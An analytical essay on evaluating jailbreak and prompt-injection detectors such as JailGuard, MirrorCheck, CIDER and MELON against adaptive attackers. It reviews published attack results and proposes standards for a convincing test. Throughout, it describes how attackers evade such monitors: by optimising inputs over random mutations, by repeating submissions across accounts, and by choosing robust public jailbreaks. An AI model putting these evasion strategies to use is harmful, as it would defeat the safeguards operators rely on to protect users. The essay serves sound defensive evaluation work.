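Text can't be adjusted smoothly the way pixel values can. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call gradient attacks on language-model prompts unreliable. They recommend gradient-free methods that propose new wordings and keep those that score best.

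### What randomness costs the attacker

JailGuard draws its mutators at random, so an attacker can't know which variants an input will get. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner assume an attacker in this position, who knows the defence and the distribution of its random choices but not the particular draw. Such an attacker can still optimise an input for its average effect over the possible draws. Averaging over 20 random changes at each step takes roughly 20 times as much computation as using one.

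An attack can also stay stable when the attacker knows only roughly how the input will be changed. Athalye and colleagues optimised the surface pattern of a toy turtle against simulated angles, lighting and printing errors, then had it 3D-printed and took 100 photos. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them. It also classified a similarly made baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photos. Both attacks worked in most photos even though the simulation only approximated the real camera and printer.

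Randomness helps an attacker who can try again. An attack that works on 80% of tries gets past JailGuard and produces a harmful answer about 13% of the time. If it is submitted ten times, with new variants each time, it succeeds at least once in about 76% of cases. The operator's best defense is to count flags per user and block accounts with many. JailGuard would flag about eight in ten of this attacker's submissions, compared with about two in ten harmless questions about pictures. Blocking would limit repeated tries, although an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

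### JailGuard's own adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues tested one adaptive attack on JailGuard. JailGuard's targeted text mutators identify the most important sentences in a prompt by counting words, so an attacker who knows this can add harmless text that draws the mutators away from the attack. The test used 200 attack prompts modified this way, with GPT-3.5 as the protected model. All the inputs were attacks, so the reported accuracy is the same as recall.

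| Mutator | Original attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Targeted Insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random Replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Random Insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The largest drop was 12 prompts. The two random mutators do not select sentences, so an attacker cannot mislead them, yet their results also dropped by three or four prompts. Targeted Insertion, the only one of the four in JailGuard's default mixture, dropped no more than its random counterpart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that JailGuard resists adaptive attacks because a misled mutator still makes random changes elsewhere in the prompt.

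The test is too narrow to support the conclusion. The added text affects which sentences change, but the attacker did not try to keep the model's answers consistent, which is what the divergence score checks. The attack also followed a fixed recipe, regardless of whether the detector had flagged earlier versions. If the extra text stopped some prompts from working, the model would have refused them and JailGuard would have counted them as caught. The test covered single mutators, not the default mixture, and included no images.

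Attackers have the strongest tools on images, because pixels can be optimised gradually. Of the three image mutators in JailGuard's default mixture, rotation is one that Athalye and colleagues handled, blur is a smooth operation, and posterisation is a kind of rounding that approximate gradients address. No published attack appears to combine these techniques against JailGuard, so its 88.25% recall on images is untested against attackers who try to evade it.

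### Two white-box tests of MirrorCheck

Fares and colleagues went further by assuming an attacker who knows the protected model, the generators, all the image encoders and the detection rule. To get gradients through the words, they trained a small network on 34,000 ImageNet images to translate the captioning model's internal features into the form the generator expects. The attack then tries to force a chosen caption while keeping the original and redrawn pictures similar, averaged over the detector's random choices.

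In the first test, they attacked ten images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 over 100 optimisation steps. Detection improved with more encoders. At the highest noise level, it rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. With at least seven encoders, it exceeded 98% at every noise level.

With only ten images, a detector that catches every attack could still plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 74%. The step budget was also small. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks until they stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

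The second test used a different objective and varied what the attacker knew. The detector used one to five CLIP encoders, and the attacker substituted similar ones for any they did not know. The figures are detection rates.

| Encoders in the detector | Fixed, attacker knows all | Fixed, all but one | Randomised, attacker knows all | Randomised, all but one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
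| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Fares and colleagues say that detection remains high when the attacker knows every encoder. That is fair for five randomised encoders but generous for the other results in that column. The score of 0.50 with one known encoder is poor, whether it means that half the attacks got through or that the detector did no better than chance on a mixed set. Every figure is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests about 20 test cases, so a difference of 0.05 may come from a single image.

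The two tests use different encoders, so their results can't be compared cell by cell. Still, when one attack finds a weakness that another misses, the more successful attack is a better measure of the detector's strength. Here the second attack was more successful, and it was reported only in the supplementary material.

The adaptive images that evaded MirrorCheck had a weaker effect than ordinary attack images, because the model's captions were further from the attacker's chosen caption. However, neither test included a jailbreak, and a jailbreak doesn't require a false caption.

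### CIDER

In their comparison, Fares and colleagues tested CIDER only against static attacks, and there appears to be no published test in which the attacker knew about CIDER. Such an attacker would only have to avoid a large drop in similarity between image and text, and could try to do this by writing text that has little similarity to the image in the first place. This may already happen with MML's scrambled requests.

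The check still limits attackers who rely on a close match between the image and a harmful request, and the images CIDER was designed to catch seem to rely on one. It also compares seven denoised copies, so an attacker would have to keep the drop in similarity small for all of them. Nobody seems to have measured how hard that is.

### What independent attackers found in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, is the largest independent test of defences for language models. The researchers attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, but did not test JailGuard, CIDER or MirrorCheck. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

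The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was largest for the defences that had looked best against the fixed set. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark for agents, and an adaptive search raised this to 96%. For two defences that emphasise the user's real request in the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

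One of the 12, MELON, is similar to the consistency check. It protects agents that read emails or web pages by running the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material it read and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection. JailGuard does the reverse and treats disagreement as suspicious.

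Without information about MELON's second run, an automated search beat MELON 76% of the time on the open model Llama 3.3 by finding injections that happened to work only in the first run. With full information about MELON, the search found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. People in a public competition found another 69 successful injections.

This is the closest published evidence on how an informed attacker fares against a detector that reruns the model, but it doesn't transfer directly to JailGuard. MELON's attacker needs the model to behave differently in one known alternative situation, while JailGuard's attacker needs it to behave the same way in eight random ones, which may be harder. The 76% figure is more broadly relevant because the search got past the check mostly by trying many inputs, without any theory of how the check worked.

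More than 500 people entered the competition, and on a selected set of defences and tasks they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares many people with one program, but the operator of a popular chatbot also has to defend against many people.

### Choosing an attack that was never brittle

An attacker may not need to optimise anything to build an attack that stays stable when the input is changed. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* separates attacks that tune pixels from attacks that rework the request, such as MML. An attacker who knows that a chatbot compares answers across altered copies of an input can choose from the second group, or use readable text as FigStep does. JailGuard did poorly against both.

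Choosing a public attack that already works reliably is probably a more realistic threat than expectation over transformation, because it requires no access to weights and hardly any computation. It is still adaptive, since the attacker chooses the attack with the detector in mind. However, these attacks depend on the model. One that reliably works on an open model from 2024 may fail every time on a newer model with better safety training, which refuses the request without help from the detector.

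### What defenders can reply

One could argue that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if a determined attacker gets through. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors in general, which they consider useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, though only as one part of a wider defence. The argument is weaker for a consistency check than for a filter that uses little compute, because the operator has to generate eight extra answers for every input, including each failed attempt by an attacker who searches by trial and error.

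Defenders can also combine several checks, so that an input has to pass all of them. Warren He and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with three detectors that different researchers had designed independently. Their attack evaded all three with only slightly more distortion than it needed to evade the strongest detector alone. Images made to evade one detector also tended to evade others, which may explain why adding detectors helped so little. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on text filters similarly got past several guardrails at once.

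Combining defenses might work better if evading one made it harder to evade another. If JailGuard were paired with a classifier for harmful answers, attackers would need answers that stay consistent when the input is altered, are useful to them and look harmless to the classifier. How much harder this would be remains untested, and content classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

The strongest reply would be a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, the family of methods to which Zhang and colleagues assign JailGuard's mutators, can provide one for a system that decides by majority vote over noisy copies. Suppose the system either refuses or complies, and that under random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ it refuses an image with probability $p > 0.5$. Then the majority stays a refusal for every image within a straight-line distance of

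$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. No attack within that distance can succeed, however clever it is.

The guarantee covers only small distances. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. An attacker who shifts every value of a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 moves it about 12.2, some 21 times as far. More noise extends the guarantee but damages ordinary answers, which already suffered at a noise level of 0.1 in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

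Randomized smoothing's guarantee covers only images close to one the system already refuses, but a jailbreaker can start from any image. The guarantee also applies only to a majority vote. JailGuard resembles smoothing but looks for a single deviating answer, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it. For text, SmoothLLM's calculation assumes that a limited number of character changes will break an adversarial suffix, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a suffix that tolerates more.

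### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test of a consistency-based detector would count an attack as successful only if the input passes the check and the user receives a harmful answer. Someone has to read those answers, because Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automated judges. Nasr and colleagues checked their own successful attacks by hand. The detector's threshold should stay fixed at a value that gives a stated false-positive rate on harmless inputs like those the service receives.

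The attackers should know the mutators, their probabilities, the scoring method and the threshold, but not the random draw. Several kinds of attacker are worth including:

- someone with the model's weights who optimises images for average success over the detector's own changes, without a limit on how much the pixels change;
- someone who can only submit inputs and see whether the system answers;
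- people who know how the detector works and try to beat it by hand;
- someone who picks existing attacks that already work on most altered copies.

The first attacker is the easiest to implement incorrectly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list signs that an optimisation is failing for technical reasons, such as a one-step attack beating one with many steps, an attack without access to the model beating one with full access, or random search finding adversarial images where gradient-based search finds none. The attack's success rate should also rise as the limit on pixel changes loosens. For classifiers, they expect it to reach 100% with no limit, because the attacker could replace the whole image. Jailbreak attacks may not reach 100% even when the optimisation works, because there may be no image that makes a well-trained model comply with a given request.

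Evaluators should run the attack until more computation no longer improves it. They should also test it on the unprotected model first, so that readers can tell whether the detector stopped the attack or the attack never worked.

Finally, the test needs at least 59 separate attacks to show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of attacks of that kind, even if it catches every one tested. Rerunning an attack with new random variants doesn't count as a separate attack.
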